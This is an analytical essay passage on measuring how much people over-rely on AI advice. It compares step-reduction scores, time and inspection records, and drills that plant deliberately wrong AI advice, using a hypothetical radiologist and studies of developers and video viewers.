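Suppose a radiologist working alone would take five steps to report on a wrist, opening three views, comparing them with an earlier image and writing the report. Fay takes two steps, reading the software's result and writing the report. She takes three fewer steps, so her score is 3/5, or 0.6, even though her report is the same as it would have been without the software.

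To validate the score, the researchers asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the rest four. Earlier research had found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Human judges also rated the plausibility of a sample of the replacement steps, and over 85% scored at least 3 out of 5.

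This is reasonable evidence that the score tracks reliance, but not that it does so better than simpler measures. The fraction of AI-written code that developers kept was almost three times as high in the one-hour group (0.152 against 0.052), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). The share of steps that involved AI differed significantly, at 16.4% against 9.7% (p = 0.03), and can be calculated without guessing how anyone would have worked alone.

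The score also depends heavily on those guesses. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.2 replaced each AI-assisted step with about eight human steps in the one-hour group and about five in the four-hour group. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in these estimates directly affect the score. They also acknowledge that time pressure was the only influence on reliance they tested, and that counting steps can miss mental effort that leaves no visible trace.

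The score is also based on an average user, so an expert who uses AI to save typing and a beginner who could not have written the code might score the same. For the beginner, the reconstructed steps describe work they could not have done. Eleven developers had moderate to high scores but understood their code well, and five of them said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build.

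### Time spent and information inspected

Researchers can also look for more direct signs that someone examined a case. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that studies less often establish how people come to rely on advice, and suggests tracking whether people consult sources or revise their answers.

The time people spend on a decision can fail to show how much of the work they have handed to AI. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent about 46% less time on a decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. They may have stopped thinking or had nothing left to resolve. Fast first choices were no less accurate than slow ones, with about 65% correct whether people took less than two seconds or more than twenty. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu (2026) reports that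 people felt they put in less effort with AI even though they took just as long.

Records of what people looked at are more useful. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos, and the researchers could see whether they watched the segment containing the answer. In about 42% of cases where an AI assistant was available, participants asked it without watching that segment. This is good evidence that they used the assistant instead of the video, and it does not require knowing what they would have answered alone.

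People can look at an AI result without checking it properly, though. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) classifies scientists' inspection of AI results as none, a glance, close or repeated, but notes that its counts do not measure how long the scientists spent or whether they caught errors. "None" is probably the most informative category, because someone who never opened a result cannot have checked it.

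### Deliberately wrong advice

People who define reliance by changed decisions can reasonably reply that if Fay doesn't check the software's answers, she will also follow it when it is wrong, and then her decision will change. Researchers can detect her habit by giving her wrong advice on cases she would get right alone.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes testing for over-reliance on AI systems in real use. An investigator edits the AI's answers or instructs it to make mistakes. Users pass the drill if they reject the bad advice, and the investigator flags them as potentially over-reliant if they accept it.

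Suppose a hospital adds false fracture marks to 20 archived X-rays of healthy wrists. Without the marks, Fay would report fractures on only 5% of these X-rays. If she reports fractures on 12 of the marked X-rays, her agreement rate is 60% and her switch rate is (0.60 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 58%. The two rates are close because she would rarely have reported a fracture without the marks.

Anyone who replies this way concedes part of the objection, however. The hospital runs the drill to learn what Fay does with ordinary X-rays, including those where the advice leaves her decision unchanged. If she could not rely on the software in those cases, the hospital could learn nothing about them from the drill.

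Applying the result to ordinary work also requires some assumptions. The hospital must know that Fay would have read the images correctly alone, since otherwise she could have made the same mistakes without the AI. She must also treat the false marks as she treats any others. This is doubtful because mistakes on easy cases are easy to notice. Someone who glances at each image might spot a mark on a plainly healthy bone, pass the drill and go on copying subtler mistakes.

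The video study suggests that wrong advice can prompt people to check. When the assistant was helpful, participants asked it and then checked the video in 7.9% of cases for short videos and 9.9% for long ones. When it was deceptive, the figures were 15.7% and 13.8%. A drill that uses wrong advice may therefore make people look more careful than they are when the advice is right.

Failing a drill doesn't prove that someone skipped the examination, either. Fay might have studied a healthy wrist closely and then concluded from the mark that she had missed something. Her answer would still have depended on the software's, but telling her to look at the images would not help, because she would already have done so.

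Fay may even have been right to defer. If the software usually reads wrist images better than she does, following it is appropriate by the standard that *In Search of Verifiability* calls "strategy-graded", and she fails the drill only because it makes the software less accurate than she had reason to expect. If the hospital still wants her to look at every image, recording which ones she opens would be a fairer test.
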